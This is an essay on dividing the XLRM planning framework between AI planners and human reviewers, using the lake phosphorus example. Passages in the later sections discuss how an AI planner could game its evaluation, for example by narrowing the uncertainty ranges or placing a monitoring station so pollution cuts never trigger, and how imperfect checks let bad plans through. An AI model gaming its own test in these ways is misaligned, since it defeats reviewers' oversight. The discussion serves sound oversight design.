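# Dividing the XLRM planning framework between AI planners and human reviewers

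## The XLRM framework and robust decision making

The XLRM framework sorts the parts of a planning problem into four groups: the uncertainties outside the planners' control (X), the actions open to them (L, for levers), the relationships that connect actions to results (R) and the measures people use to judge those results (M). Analysts at RAND, an American non-profit research institute, use it for decisions whose consequences last decades, in fields such as water supply and climate policy. It is usually the first step of robust decision making (RDM), in which a computer tests plans against thousands of possible futures and people look for plans that do acceptably well in most of them.

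When RAND's analysts developed the method, people supplied most of the contents of the four groups and the computer worked out the consequences. AI systems can now draft plans too, which raises the question of which groups people must still control. One possible answer is to let the AI system control the levers and leave the metrics and the ranges of uncertainty to people. To judge this division, readers need to know what the four groups contain and how the method uses them.

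### Deep uncertainty

RDM is a method for problems of deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND report on very long-term policy, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right model of the forces that will shape the future, the probabilities of the uncertain quantities in that model, and the value to place on different outcomes. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), who tested a language model as a drafting aid for such problems, use the terms model uncertainty, parameter uncertainty and objective uncertainty for these three cases.

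Deep uncertainty covers disagreement as well as ignorance. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces only ordinary uncertainty, because she knows the odds. A town council faces deep uncertainty if it has no idea how much fertiliser runoff its lake can absorb and no odds to work with. If its farmers and anglers dispute what a clean lake is worth, it would still face deep uncertainty after scientists settled every factual question, because more research does not necessarily resolve disagreement.

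Conventional decision analysis handles this badly because it starts by asking what conditions will be like, then picks the best action for those conditions, and only then checks how sensitive the choice is to the assumptions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2015), in *A New Decision Science for Complex Systems*, call this "agree on assumptions" and warn that it invites gridlock when rival camps each bring their own analysis. In RDM, analysts work in reverse, starting from a proposed plan, looking for the conditions under which it would fail, and then changing the plan to reduce those weaknesses. The parties can then support the same action while still disagreeing about the future. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the method as a way to improve decisions rather than predictions.

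### The four elements

Lempert and colleagues define the elements as follows.

- Policy levers (L) are near-term actions. In various combinations they make up the plans that decision makers want to compare. (The 2003 report's word for a plan is "strategy".)
- Exogenous uncertainties (X) are factors outside the decision makers' control that may still determine whether a plan succeeds.
- Measures (M), or metrics, are the standards by which decision makers and other interested groups would rank outcomes.
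- Relationships (R) describe how the other factors connect, and so how the future unfolds given a choice of levers and a setting of the uncertainties. In practice R is computer code.

One choice of X and one choice of R together make up a "future state of the world", or a future for short. A future includes a guess about how the world works as well as a set of numbers. Two analysts who agree on every growth rate but disagree about whether pollution does lasting damage have different futures in mind.

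The 2003 report presents XLRM modestly, as an "intellectual bookkeeping mechanism" for drawing information out of the literature and out of people, and for keeping it in order. The research team used it to organise their own deliberations and their discussions with a panel of RAND experts who stood in for stakeholders. They expected to fill in the boxes more than once, and in the XLRM table for their worked case, a study of global sustainable development, they italicised the entries they had added after the analysis was under way. Completing XLRM before the work starts and then locking it is therefore different from how the team used it.

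### How the method works

The work begins with the four lists and code that implements the relationships (R). Lempert and colleagues call this code a scenario generator to distinguish it from a forecasting model, which should reproduce the real system as closely as possible. A scenario generator should produce a wide range of plausible futures, where "plausible" means only that no available information refutes them. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than omit one that matters. Analysts can discard a far-fetched case later in the analysis, but if the ensemble (the set of simulated futures on which they test plans) lacks the future that actually arrives, they may never learn that their plan was fragile.

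Next the computer simulates every plan in every future, so the number of runs grows quickly. In one study of carbon-price policies that Lempert and colleagues described in 2015, the analysts tested nine policies in 6,000 futures and repeated each pairing 50 times, for a total of 2.7 million runs.

People and software then look through the results for promising plans, often using maps that show how a plan performs as two of the uncertainties vary. A conventional analysis would stop about here and recommend the best plan, leaving anyone who disliked it to challenge the assumptions. In RDM, the analysts challenge the plan themselves by searching for futures in which it performs badly, or for a set of values by which its results look unacceptable. If they find one, they look for another plan that also handles the new problem, and then test that plan the same way.

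Plans that last through several rounds tend to be adaptive. An adaptive plan specifies the first actions, what to monitor, and how the actions will change based on the results. For example, a firm launches a product in a test market and decides beforehand to expand if the product sells and withdraw it if it doesn't.

The search for futures that break a plan has no natural end. Analysts stop when they run out of time, money or ideas, and by then they usually know of some futures in which their best plan still fails. At that point, Lempert and colleagues bring probabilities back in. They calculate how likely those futures would have to be for a rival plan to become the better bet, rather than estimating how likely they are, and leave senior decision makers to judge whether the true odds are above or below that figure. They acknowledge that this does not prove one plan superior in every possible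 future. The method provides an inductive argument from a large and well-chosen sample of cases, and the strength of that argument depends on the quality of the sample.

### What the computer does and what people do

The 2003 report has a diagram of this loop that is directly relevant to the division of labour. Alternative plans and future states of the world combine to form the scenario ensemble, which here means every pairing of a plan with a future. The ensemble then yields candidate robust plans. Five lettered paths connect the parts.

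| Path | What happens | Who does it, according to the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| a | The runs point to plans that may be robust | Computer |
| b | A search finds futures that break a candidate | Computer |
| c | A search finds alternative plans that might hold up | Computer |
| d | New plans join the list | People |
| e | New surprises join the futures | People |

The main allocation is clear enough, but the report's text divides the work less strictly than the diagram does. It attributes path a to a "human-computer team", and in the worked case human analysts guided part of the search on path b.

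On path c, the computer can propose levers only within the range of plans that the code can represent. Suppose the code for a lakeside town contains one kind of action, a yearly limit on pollution. A search along path c can try any sequence of limits, but it cannot produce a water treatment plant, because the code has no way to represent one. Somebody has to think of the plant and add it to the code, which is path d. Lempert and colleagues had to do this in their own study. When no setting of their first lever proved robust, they devised another kind of plan and extended the code to include it.

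The report therefore relies on people to supply levers as well as uncertainties, based on a comparison of what humans and computers are good at. People recognise patterns, form hypotheses and carry practical knowledge that is hard to put into equations. But they are poor at following long chains of cause and effect. The report cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that mental simulations usually involve no more than three key variables and six transitions. People also talk themselves into things easily. Computers can trace a chain of any length and will search for counterexamples to a favourite plan just as they would for any other.

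This was a fair description of software in 2003. It fits less well now that a language model can suggest a treatment plant without anyone having coded one. If path d belongs to people only because computers lack ideas, the argument for keeping it there is now much weaker. The same is true of path e, since a system that can suggest new actions can presumably suggest new surprises. A design that gives levers to an AI system and keeps uncertainties for people needs another reason for separating the two jobs, because in 2003 both were given to people for the same reason.

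The diagram has no path for new metrics. The accompanying text partly makes up for this. It says analysts can break a plan by finding a value system under which it does badly, and that they should explore metrics as thoroughly as the other three elements.

### Regret

To search millions of runs for a robust plan, the computer has to have a number to search on. Lempert and colleagues use regret, an idea they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. The regret of a plan in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result that any plan on the list achieves in that same future:

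$$\text{Regret}_m(j,f)=\max_{j'}\big[\text{Performance}_m(j',f)\big]-\text{Performance}_m(j,f)$$

Here *j* is the plan under examination, *f* is the future and *m* is the metric. The symbol *j′* stands for each plan on the list in turn, so the first term is the best performer's result in future *f*, and that plan's own regret is zero.

Take two plans and two futures, with higher scores better.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Largest regret |
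|---|---|---|---|
| Score of plan A | 10 | 4 | |
| Score of plan B | 6 | 7 | |
| Regret of plan A | 10 − 10 = 0 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 3 |
| Regret of plan B | 10 − 6 = 4 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 4 |

In future 1 the best score is 10, so A has no regret and B has a regret of 4. In future 2 the best score is 7, so A has a regret of 3 and B has none. Someone who wants to minimize the largest regret will choose A, but someone who compares only the worst scores (4 for A, 6 for B) will choose B.

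The 2003 report also gives a relative version of regret, which divides the regret by the best score in that future. The rationale is that falling $100 short matters more when the best plan earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. In the table above, B's relative regret in future 1 is 4/10, or 0.40, and A's in future 2 is 3/7, or about 0.43. B now has the smaller maximum relative regret, so the recommendation changes from A to B, even though the plans, futures and scores are the same.

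Regret also measures a plan only against the other plans that somebody has put on the list, not against any standard of a good result. If every plan on the list ends in disaster in some future, the least disastrous one has zero regret there.

Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust when its regret stays small over a wide range of futures and across several metrics. The formula has a subscript *m* because each metric produces its own table of regrets, and a plan with low regret in one table may have high regret in another.

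### The lake problem

The lake problem is a small standard example that recurs in this report. A hypothetical town sits beside a shallow lake. Its farms and industry earn money and release phosphorus into the water, and each year the town must decide how much to release. The lake clears some phosphorus by itself, but past a certain level it flips into a murky, algae-ridden state (eutrophication) and does not recover.

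Carpenter and colleagues developed the model in 1999 from the behaviour of real lakes. Singh, Reed and Keller use it in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (2015) to represent a broad class of problems with tipping points, such as fishery collapse and abrupt climate change. Quinn, Reed and Keller call it a classic teaching example in *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management* (2017), and researchers still use it to test new methods. For example, *Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design* (2026) includes a version in which an optimiser must choose 100 yearly releases and test them on 100 inflow scenarios.

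The lake changes from one year to the next according to an equation that Pei and colleagues set out in full. They write *X* for the phosphorus in the lake. Since X already stands for uncertainties in XLRM, the version here uses *P*:

$$P_{t+1}=P_t+a_t+\frac{P_t^{\,q}}{1+P_t^{\,q}}-bP_t+\epsilon_t$$

The equation starts with this year's phosphorus, *P<sub>t</sub>*, and calculates next year's. It adds *a<sub>t</sub>*, the amount the town releases. The fraction represents recycling, in which phosphorus that had settled into the lake bed returns to the water. Recycling is tiny when the lake is clean and rises steeply as the lake gets dirtier, and the exponent *q* controls how steeply. The term *bP<sub>t</sub>* is the phosphorus the lake loses through outflow, settling and uptake by living things, where *b* is the removal rate. The term *ε<sub>t</sub>* is the natural inflow of phosphorus, which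 does not depend on what the town does. It varies randomly from year to year, following a lognormal distribution (one that allows only positive values and has a long upper tail) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. All the quantities are dimensionless, so a release of 0.02 does not correspond to any number of kilograms.

The tipping point is the level at which recycling equals removal. Singh and colleagues set *q* to 2 and *b* to 0.42. With those values and no inflow of any kind, recycling and removal balance at a phosphorus level of about 0.54. At a level of 0.40, the lake removes 0.168 in a year and recycles 0.138, so it slowly clears. At 0.60, it removes 0.252 and recycles 0.265, so phosphorus keeps rising even if the town shuts every farm and factory, until it levels off at about 1.84.

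When *q* is 2, recycling can never exceed half the phosphorus in the water, so a lake with a removal rate *b* above 0.5 always clears once the inflows stop. An error of a tenth in *b* can therefore lead planners to misjudge whether the lake would recover from pollution.

The equation also shows how a search can find a future in which a plan fails. If the town releases 0.04 every year and nature adds nothing, the phosphorus settles at a safe level of about 0.14. If nature adds a steady 0.02, the total of 0.06 is more than the lake can absorb, and the phosphorus passes 0.54 in year 23. Halving the release to 0.02 brings the lake back to 0.14. In the diagram, a search along path b would find the second future, and a search along path c would then propose the smaller release. A person on path d might suggest cutting releases whenever the measured phosphorus rises above a set level.

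Singh and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. They optimised a plan as though nothing were uncertain, then tested it against 10,000 random series of natural inflows. It scored only 11 percent on reliability, their metric for keeping the lake below the threshold. A plan optimised with the random inflows included scored 98 percent. The town would not know which inflow distribution was right, so the researchers then used nine different ones to represent deep uncertainty, which gave them an ensemble of 90,000 futures.

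On the other side of the ledger is the money. Pei and colleagues compute the town's total benefit as

$$f_{\text{economic}}=\sum_{t}\alpha\,a_t\,\delta^{t}$$

where *α* converts pollution into economic benefit and *δ*, the discount factor, shrinks benefits that arrive later. With a *δ* of 0.98, a benefit 50 years away counts for a little over a third of the same benefit today.

The parts of the problem sort into XLRM like this.

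| Element | In the lake problem |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | Removal rate *b*; recycling exponent *q*; mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the natural inflow |
| Levers (L) | The town's release *a<sub>t</sub>* in each year |
| Relationships (R) | The equation for the lake's phosphorus |
| Metrics (M) | Discounted economic benefit; keeping the lake below its tipping point |

Classifying the discount factor *δ* took some judgement. Pei and colleagues list it among the deep uncertainties, next to the removal rate, while Lempert and colleagues, in their own study, put the discount rate with the measures. The second choice seems better, because how much the future should count is a question of values that no measurement of the lake will settle. When different parties control different letters, though, classifying an item also determines who controls it.

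The other entry is the second metric. Pei and colleagues say that the town wants to avoid eutrophication, but the only objective function in their list of components is the economic one, and they list the threshold under "other components". The benefit formula contains no term for the state of the lake, so releasing 0.04 a year always yields exactly twice the benefit of releasing 0.02. If benefit were the only metric and these were the only two plans, releasing 0.04 would have zero regret in every future, even those in which the lake becomes eutrophic.

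## The proposed division and the argument for it

The proposed design leaves the metrics and the ranges of uncertainty to people. One reason to leave them the metrics is that a town that forgets to list the state of its lake as a metric can end up with a polluted lake, however good its planner is.

### The procedure

In the design, planners are AI systems that propose levers and plans, and reviewers are people with authority over parts of the framework. They work in five steps.

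1. Reviewers write the metrics and set a range for each uncertainty.
2. Reviewers freeze both, so that nobody can change them while the planners work.
3. Planners submit levers, combined into plans.
4. A model runs every plan in futures drawn from the ranges and reports the results on each metric.
5. Reviewers choose a plan or turn them all down.

In the lakeside town, the council might list discounted benefit and the number of years the lake stays below its tipping point as its metrics. The council might also let the natural inflow of phosphorus vary from 0 to 0.02 a year. A planner could then submit two plans, one with a fixed release of 0.02 and one that starts at 0.04 and cuts back when phosphorus rises. The council would see how both perform and pick one.

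Freezing the lists is the main departure from RAND's practice, which is to revise them partway through. Reviewers could reopen their lists after a round and freeze them again for the next, which would bring the procedure closer to RAND's.

None of the five steps covers writing the model. If a planner proposes a treatment plant, someone must write the code that calculates how much phosphorus the plant removes, and a planner that wrote that code would be evaluating its own proposal. The steps also omit the robustness rule, which turns a plan's results across all futures into one verdict. It seems safest to freeze the rule along with the metrics, since changing the rule can reverse a recommendation.

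### Four powers over an element

It is too loose to say that someone "controls" the levers or the metrics, because at least four powers are involved.

- Drafting is writing the first version of an element.
- Amending is changing a version that already exists.
- Vetoing is blocking a version without being able to replace it.
- Final approval is deciding which version counts. Whoever holds this power fixes the element, even if someone else wrote all of it.

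The design distributes them as follows.

| Element | Drafting | Amending | Vetoing | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics (M) | Reviewers | Reviewers, until the freeze | Reviewers | Reviewers |
| Uncertainty ranges (X) | Reviewers | Reviewers, until the freeze | Reviewers | Reviewers |
| Levers (L) | Planners | Planners | Reviewers, by rejecting plans | Reviewers, by choosing a plan |
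| Relationships (R) | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned |

So the planners do not fix the levers. They draft them, and people still decide what the town does.

Choosing from a list is a weak form of control, though. Picking one of eight plans conveys three bits of information about what the reviewers want, and the planner decides everything else in the plan. Even a choice among four billion plans would convey only 32 bits, while a detailed plan contains thousands. Reviewers can convey more by comparing plans in pairs and telling the planner each result. The procedure would allow this because it freezes only the test, so the plans can still change.

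Drafting also has more influence than it seems to. When Pei and colleagues chose a language model to formalise planning problems, they rejected the "Thinking" version of ChatGPT 5.2 partly because it kept adding components that were not in the problem description. They could see the additions because they had a finished description to compare the output with. Reviewers who have no such description cannot check an AI system's first draft in this way.

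### Has anyone published this division?

No published work appears to assign the four XLRM elements in exactly this way. The design combines parts of several related proposals.

This division differs from standard practice, in which stakeholders help to identify all four elements, according to Pei and colleagues. Workman et al. (2021), who apply the method to climate policy, likewise begin with a joint definition of goals, values, policy options and uncertainties. RAND calls the process "deliberation with analysis", and Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes it can repair the broken conversation between experts, decision makers and the public. Having an AI planner identify the levers would remove part of that conversation. Farmers and anglers who devise a plan together may learn what the other side can accept, which they would not learn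 by scoring a machine's plans.

Recent work with AI systems divides the job differently. Pei and colleagues had a language model draft all the elements, including the code, while people checked each draft. *YUKTI* (2026) nearly reverses the proposed division. It starts with a decision maker who already knows the levers, the signals to watch and the limits to respect, and uses a language model to turn that knowledge into a formal problem.

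Zeng, Voinov and colleagues (2026) go furthest towards automation in *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)*. Their software identifies the stakeholders and uncertainties, then creates AI "experts" to work out what might happen. They tried it on the Dutch nitrogen crisis, a conflict over emissions that damage nature reserves, and it produced two pathways from 2026 to 2041. Both assume, perhaps sensibly, that the public will be slow to accept the policies, so a minister could not use them to learn how a policy would fare with public support.

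*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) offers the closest match to this division. It concerns decisions under deep uncertainty but does not use XLRM. The assistant proposes and tests, while the expert controls the goals, the standards of evidence and the final commitments. Software records every premise behind a decision and marks each as draft, contested, committed or rejected. It blocks any action that depends on a premise not marked committed, unless the expert records an override.

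Jain also allows the assistant to challenge the metrics. In his example, a physics teacher plans to move a student on once the student gets 80 percent of routine drills right. The student reaches 85 percent but can't explain the idea behind the drills, so the assistant marks the premise "drill score implies transfer" as contested and suggests a better check. A planner that couldn't change the metrics would have kept producing drills. Jain offers this as an illustration, and the paper reports no experiment comparing the two arrangements.

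### Futarchy

The oldest of the related proposals predates language models. The economist Robin Hanson has circulated versions of it since 2000, according to his web page *Futarchy*. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), Hanson proposes that voters say what they want and speculators say how to get it. Elected representatives would oversee how national welfare is measured after the fact, and betting markets would decide which policies to adopt.

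Suppose a country is considering a new tax. Traders in one market bet on what welfare will be if the tax passes, and traders in another bet on what it will be if the tax fails. If the first market's forecast is a welfare score of 105 and the second's is 100, the tax passes. Officials then cancel the bets in the second market and return the money, and traders in the first market win or lose according to the welfare that officials later measure. To profit, a trader has to predict well, whatever she thinks of the tax.

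Hanson would split the work because democracy aggregates both information and values and, in his view, does only the first badly. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that he would change how governments aggregate information but not how they aggregate values.

The proposed division follows Hanson's slogan for metrics but departs from it on uncertainties. How fast a lake clears is a belief, so under futarchy traders would settle it through their bets, whereas the proposed division gives the question to reviewers. It also leaves the final choice to people, while under futarchy the markets determine it. Futarchy therefore supports giving people control over the metrics, but giving them the uncertainty ranges as well requires a separate argument.

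### Open agencies and the steering wheel

Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed a similar separation for AI systems. His "open agency" splits an agent's work into roles. He was responding to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that has goals, makes plans and acts on them out of sight.

People state a goal as a prompt, and several generative models produce a variety of plans. Separate systems criticise and compare the plans to help with the selection, and most are discarded. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while monitors track the results and guide revisions. Drexler argues that such a planner has no goal of its own to defend, because people supply the goal and can replace it.

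The design borrows its third step from this model, along with the separation between proposing and evaluating. But Drexler does not say who should decide which futures a plan must survive. He describes an open agency as a set of roles, any or all of which the same highly capable AI model could fill. Naming planning and evaluation as separate roles in the proposed division therefore does not make them independent, since a critic built from the same model as the planner may have the same blind spots.

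Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave such arrangements a popular metaphor in the title of his February 2025 essay, "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". He thinks people can give a small amount of high-quality judgement while AI systems do most of the work, and he cites futarchy as one example.

Another of his examples is dividing money among many open-source software projects. No jury could assess them all, so the jury judges a small sample. Anyone may enter an AI system that answers every question, and the rules favour the entrants whose answers best match the jury's on the sample. The people in this scheme steer by judging cases rather than by writing down a metric, which could suit values that are easier to recognise than to define.

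### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most developed work related to this design is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan (Dalrymple 2024, *Safeguarded AI*) centres on a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed limits.

AI systems first help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid. They also help write specifications, which are exact statements of acceptable behaviour (for example, an upper limit on the probability that someone gets hurt). Teams of people audit the model, because every later guarantee depends on it, and stakeholders deliberate about how much risk to accept. AI systems then search for a proof that the grid's controller meets the specification, and a small, simple program checks the proof. If the check fails during operation, a more cautious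 backup controller takes over.

This resembles the proposed division because untrusted systems search while people decide what counts as acceptable. But Dalrymple expects AI systems to help draft the specifications and the model, and relies on people to audit and approve them. In terms of the four powers, people keep final approval but share the drafting with AI systems.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated team that would train specialised AI systems for the gatekeeper process. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports Dalrymple's explanation that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the abilities he wanted to pay for would probably arrive without the funding. The programme instead widened its work on tools for mathematical modelling and checking.

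In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the thesis published in May 2026, Ammann says that £18 million moved to the tools. The programme no longer counts on timely international agreement on gatekeepers and now puts more emphasis on making society resilient. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit carefully. She also asks how to make the choices in a specification legitimate to the people they affect.

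The pivot fits the reasoning behind the proposed division. ARIA decided it did not need to pay for skill at finding solutions, and instead funded work on stating problems and checking answers. This is a funder's bet, however, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann says that if the work succeeds, a small human team will reliably steer a much larger fleet of AI agents.

### The argument in four premises

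These proposals suggest an argument for the design.

1. Metrics express values, and the people a plan affects have authority over those values.
2. Whoever takes a test must not set it.
3. An untrusted proposal does no harm if people check it well.
4. Setting the test takes less skill than finding the plan.

The premise about authority does not depend on people being good at writing metrics. An AI system might predict exactly how the town would trade farm income against clean water, but predicting the town's consent is not the same as getting it. Whether people can state such trade-offs before they see any plans is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed.

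The same premise also applies to some levers. A town may object to evicting farmers even if eviction scores best on every metric. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* lets the measure of welfare include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. Reviewers could likewise add a metric for evictions, provided they think of it before the freeze.

This argument gives people no special authority over the ranges, though. The lake's removal rate is a fact about the lake, so the town has no right to decide it. Values still affect the choice of range, since a cautious town may want to test against rarer disasters. That choice is a good example of why the economist Tyler Cowen has doubted that values and beliefs separate as easily as Hanson's slogan requires.

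The case for keeping the ranges with people therefore rests mostly on the rule against setting one's own test. In the lake equation, for example, with the earlier removal rate of 0.42, the lake can absorb steady releases and natural inflow totaling about 0.046 a year before it tips. A plan to release 0.04 is safe only while the natural inflow stays below about 0.006. If the range for steady inflows runs from 0 to 0.02, the plan eventually tips the lake across about two-thirds of that range. A planner who could lower the top of the range to 0.005 could make the same plan pass everywhere without changing the releases.

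A language model can suggest both levers and uncertainties, but the reason for treating them differently is that a new lever gives the reviewers one more option, while a change to the uncertainty ranges alters how every plan is evaluated.

However, the rule only excludes the planner, which does not mean that the reviewers should write the ranges themselves. An independent scientific agency would satisfy the rule, and so might a separate AI system with no stake in which plan wins. Hanson's paper similarly requires the agencies that measure welfare to be independent enough that changes in other institutions do not sway their results.

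### How far checking can go

The remaining premises are about skill, and certificates are a good example in their favour. Some claims come with a certificate, which is evidence that is much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple wants to rely on certificates so that a black-box system can do the hard search without anyone having to trust it.

Suppose the town releases 0.02 a year and nature adds no more than 0.02 in any year. A planner claims that phosphorus will never rise above 0.20. Next year's level is highest when this year's level and the inflow are both at their maximum, so reviewers need to check only that case:

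$$0.20+0.04+\frac{0.20^2}{1+0.20^2}-0.42\times0.20\approx0.194$$

The result is below 0.20. A lake that starts at or under 0.20 will therefore still be there next year, and by the same reasoning every year after that. One line of arithmetic covers every possible sequence of inflows up to the limit, and the planner's honesty doesn't matter. (If the inflow has no firm upper limit, as in the lognormal version of the problem, the certificate has to give a probability instead.)

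If the true removal rate is 0.30, the same calculation gives about 0.218, so the certificate fails. The lake could then absorb only about 0.023 a year, and a steady total of 0.04 would tip it. The original proof contained no mistake, but it assumed the wrong removal rate. This is what Ammann means by trust concentrating in the assumptions.

Certificates will also be scarce for the problems that robust decision making is meant to address. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications exclude fields where the main difficulty is a lack of scientific consensus, as well as systems that are unpredictable in principle. Deep uncertainty often begins with that lack of consensus. Ammann does include climate and ecological models, but says that the target for them may have to shift from correctness to consistency. Jain argues that there is no easy way to score the reasoning behind decisions made under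 deep uncertainty. Instead of a certificate, reviewers usually get a plan's results in a sample of futures, produced by an incomplete model.

A planner that searches hard will find what the model leaves out, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If a check catches 99 percent of bad plans, its errors are independent, and a planner submits 500 bad plans, the chance that at least one passes is over 99 percent. Reviewers who then choose the best-looking plan that passed may well choose a bad one. The claim that an untrusted proposal is harmless holds if the check is perfect, but with an imperfect check it becomes less reliable as the number of proposals grows.

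Drexler answers that people and other systems can read the plans in an open agency, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. One reader replied that a readable plan is not evidence of honest planning, and that researchers would also have to examine the activity inside the AI system as it produced the plan to know whether the plan is deceptive.

The reply is right about what a document can show. A plan might cut releases whenever a monitoring station records high phosphorus, but put the station beside the cleanest stream that feeds the lake. Every sentence in the plan could be true, and the plan would pass because the model treats the station's reading as the level in the whole lake. Reviewers could read it several times without asking why the station is there. The planner might have chosen the spot honestly, because it was cheap, or dishonestly, because readings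 there would never be high enough to trigger the cuts.

Still, the planner's motive matters only where the check has gaps. If the model had included the difference between the stream and the lake, the plan would have failed the check whatever the planner's motive. Reviewers who can't look inside the planner can at least look for gaps, for instance by paying a separate team to find ways to make the plan they are about to choose fail.

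That work takes skill, which casts doubt on the last premise. Asking for a clean lake and a good income is easier than finding a hundred yearly releases that deliver both. But a usable test also needs a range for the removal rate, and judging the difference between 0.42 and 0.30 takes lake scientists. The test must also cover plans that nobody has thought of yet, so a more inventive planner leaves the reviewers more to anticipate before the freeze. A council that expects limits on pollution, for example, has no reason to write a metric for the sludge from a treatment plant.

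ARIA's programme treats this part as difficult. Dalrymple says his programme has to disprove the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, and Ammann wants AI tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases in their own specifications. If reviewers need that much help to write a test, they would do better to let an AI system other than the planner draft parts of it, and to spend their own effort amending and approving the draft.

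## Whether people can fix the metrics in advance

A town can have the authority to set its own metrics and still be unable to set them well before seeing any plans. If it sets them badly, a capable planner will produce plans that score well on the wrong metrics.

Researchers have tested whether people can list what they care about, though no experiment can settle who has authority.

### The objectives people forget

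Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. The researchers then gave them a master list of about 30 possible objectives, such as a school's location, and asked them to tick the ones that mattered. The students then matched the ticked items against their own lists. Any ticked item without a match was an objective the student cared about but had not written down.

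| | Full-time students choosing an MBA | Executive students choosing an MBA | Students choosing a summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Missing from the student's own list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share missing | 56% | 54% | 53% |

All three groups left out a little over half of the objectives they later ticked. The true share may be higher, since the researchers accepted every match the students claimed, including one student's match between an enjoyable environment and making good networking contacts.

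Many of the forgotten objectives were important. The executive students ranked their top ten by email a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of unaided. Thirty-five percent had failed to list the objective they now ranked first, and 79 percent had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students were in the middle of making their decision, and they still forgot more than half of their objectives even though they had a week to think, received a reminder partway through and could ask other people for ideas. They rated the importance of the forgotten objectives at 6.8 on average on a nine-point scale, and the remembered ones at 7.4.

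The ratings suggest that the master list did not inflate the count just because ticking a box is easy. The researchers included an objective that no student had mentioned, to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention, and its average rating was only 2.9. Some students may still have come to care about an objective because they saw it on a list. For a town council, it hardly matters whether members already cared about an objective or would come to care after seeing it, because either way the frozen list lacks something they would want after a little more thought.

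The same article describes how Keeney began helping Seagate, a maker of disc drives, set objectives for its new software company in 1995. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about groups such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 percent. Only one executive named any objective concerning society, although Keeney's questions covered it. The managers later agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the experiments provide, because the managers approved the list as a group and did not judge each item on it.

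Pooling several people's lists helps, and a town council would probably do better than one student. But pooling only recovers objectives that someone in the group holds. If the Seagate interviews had covered 11 people instead of 12, society might not have been on the list.

Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions. People can often recover from forgetting one. A student who leaves "near my family" off her list will probably remember it when she visits a campus 2,000 miles away. An AI planner can't recover this way, because it searches for whatever scores well on the list it has. So these results probably matter more when an AI does the planning.

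Prompts can help people list some of the objectives they would otherwise miss. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked students why they had missed so many objectives when choosing a poster for their room. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. The researchers then asked 20 doctoral students to list their objectives in choosing a dissertation topic, and to try again with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". The headings added about 30 percent more relevant objectives to the students' lists, and the additions were nearly as important to them as the originals. The students still missed roughly nine of the 22 objectives they later ticked as relevant.

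Telling people that their list was incomplete and asking for more also worked, but showing them a few examples did not clearly help. In an experiment with 158 business students, category headings raised the average list from 9.2 objectives to 12.7. Four sample objectives raised it only to about 10.5 after the researchers corrected for the entries supplied, and that increase could be due to chance. Earlier research on memory had found that people who see part of a list can find the rest harder to recall, so an AI system that starts reviewers off with three plausible metrics might narrow their thinking. Giving reviewers a long list to tick or a set of headings to fill in looks safer.

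### Choosing values and policies together

An older objection to stating values first concerns how people weigh their objectives rather than how many they remember. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagines an official who must make policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, the official would list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each he would trade for each of the others. He would then list all the possible policies and choose the one that achieves the most value. In practice, he might settle on a simple goal such as keeping prices level, add one or two others and ignore the rest.

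Lindblom, a political scientist, called the textbook method the "root" method and the practical one the "branch" method. According to *Muddling Through*, the University of Utah's course notes on his article, people using the root method clarify their values before they analyse policies, whereas in the branch method the two tasks are "closely intertwined".

The proposed division of XLRM is a root method in which a machine does the later steps. This answers part of Lindblom's complaint, because a computer can now compare more policies than any official could. It does not answer the rest, which is that people cannot say in the abstract how much of one value they would give up for another. His example is an official who has to move tenants out of condemned buildings and wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants decent homes and avoid friction with their new neighbours. Ranking these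 aims does not help much, because the official has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a given amount of friction, and that depends on how much of each the official already faces.

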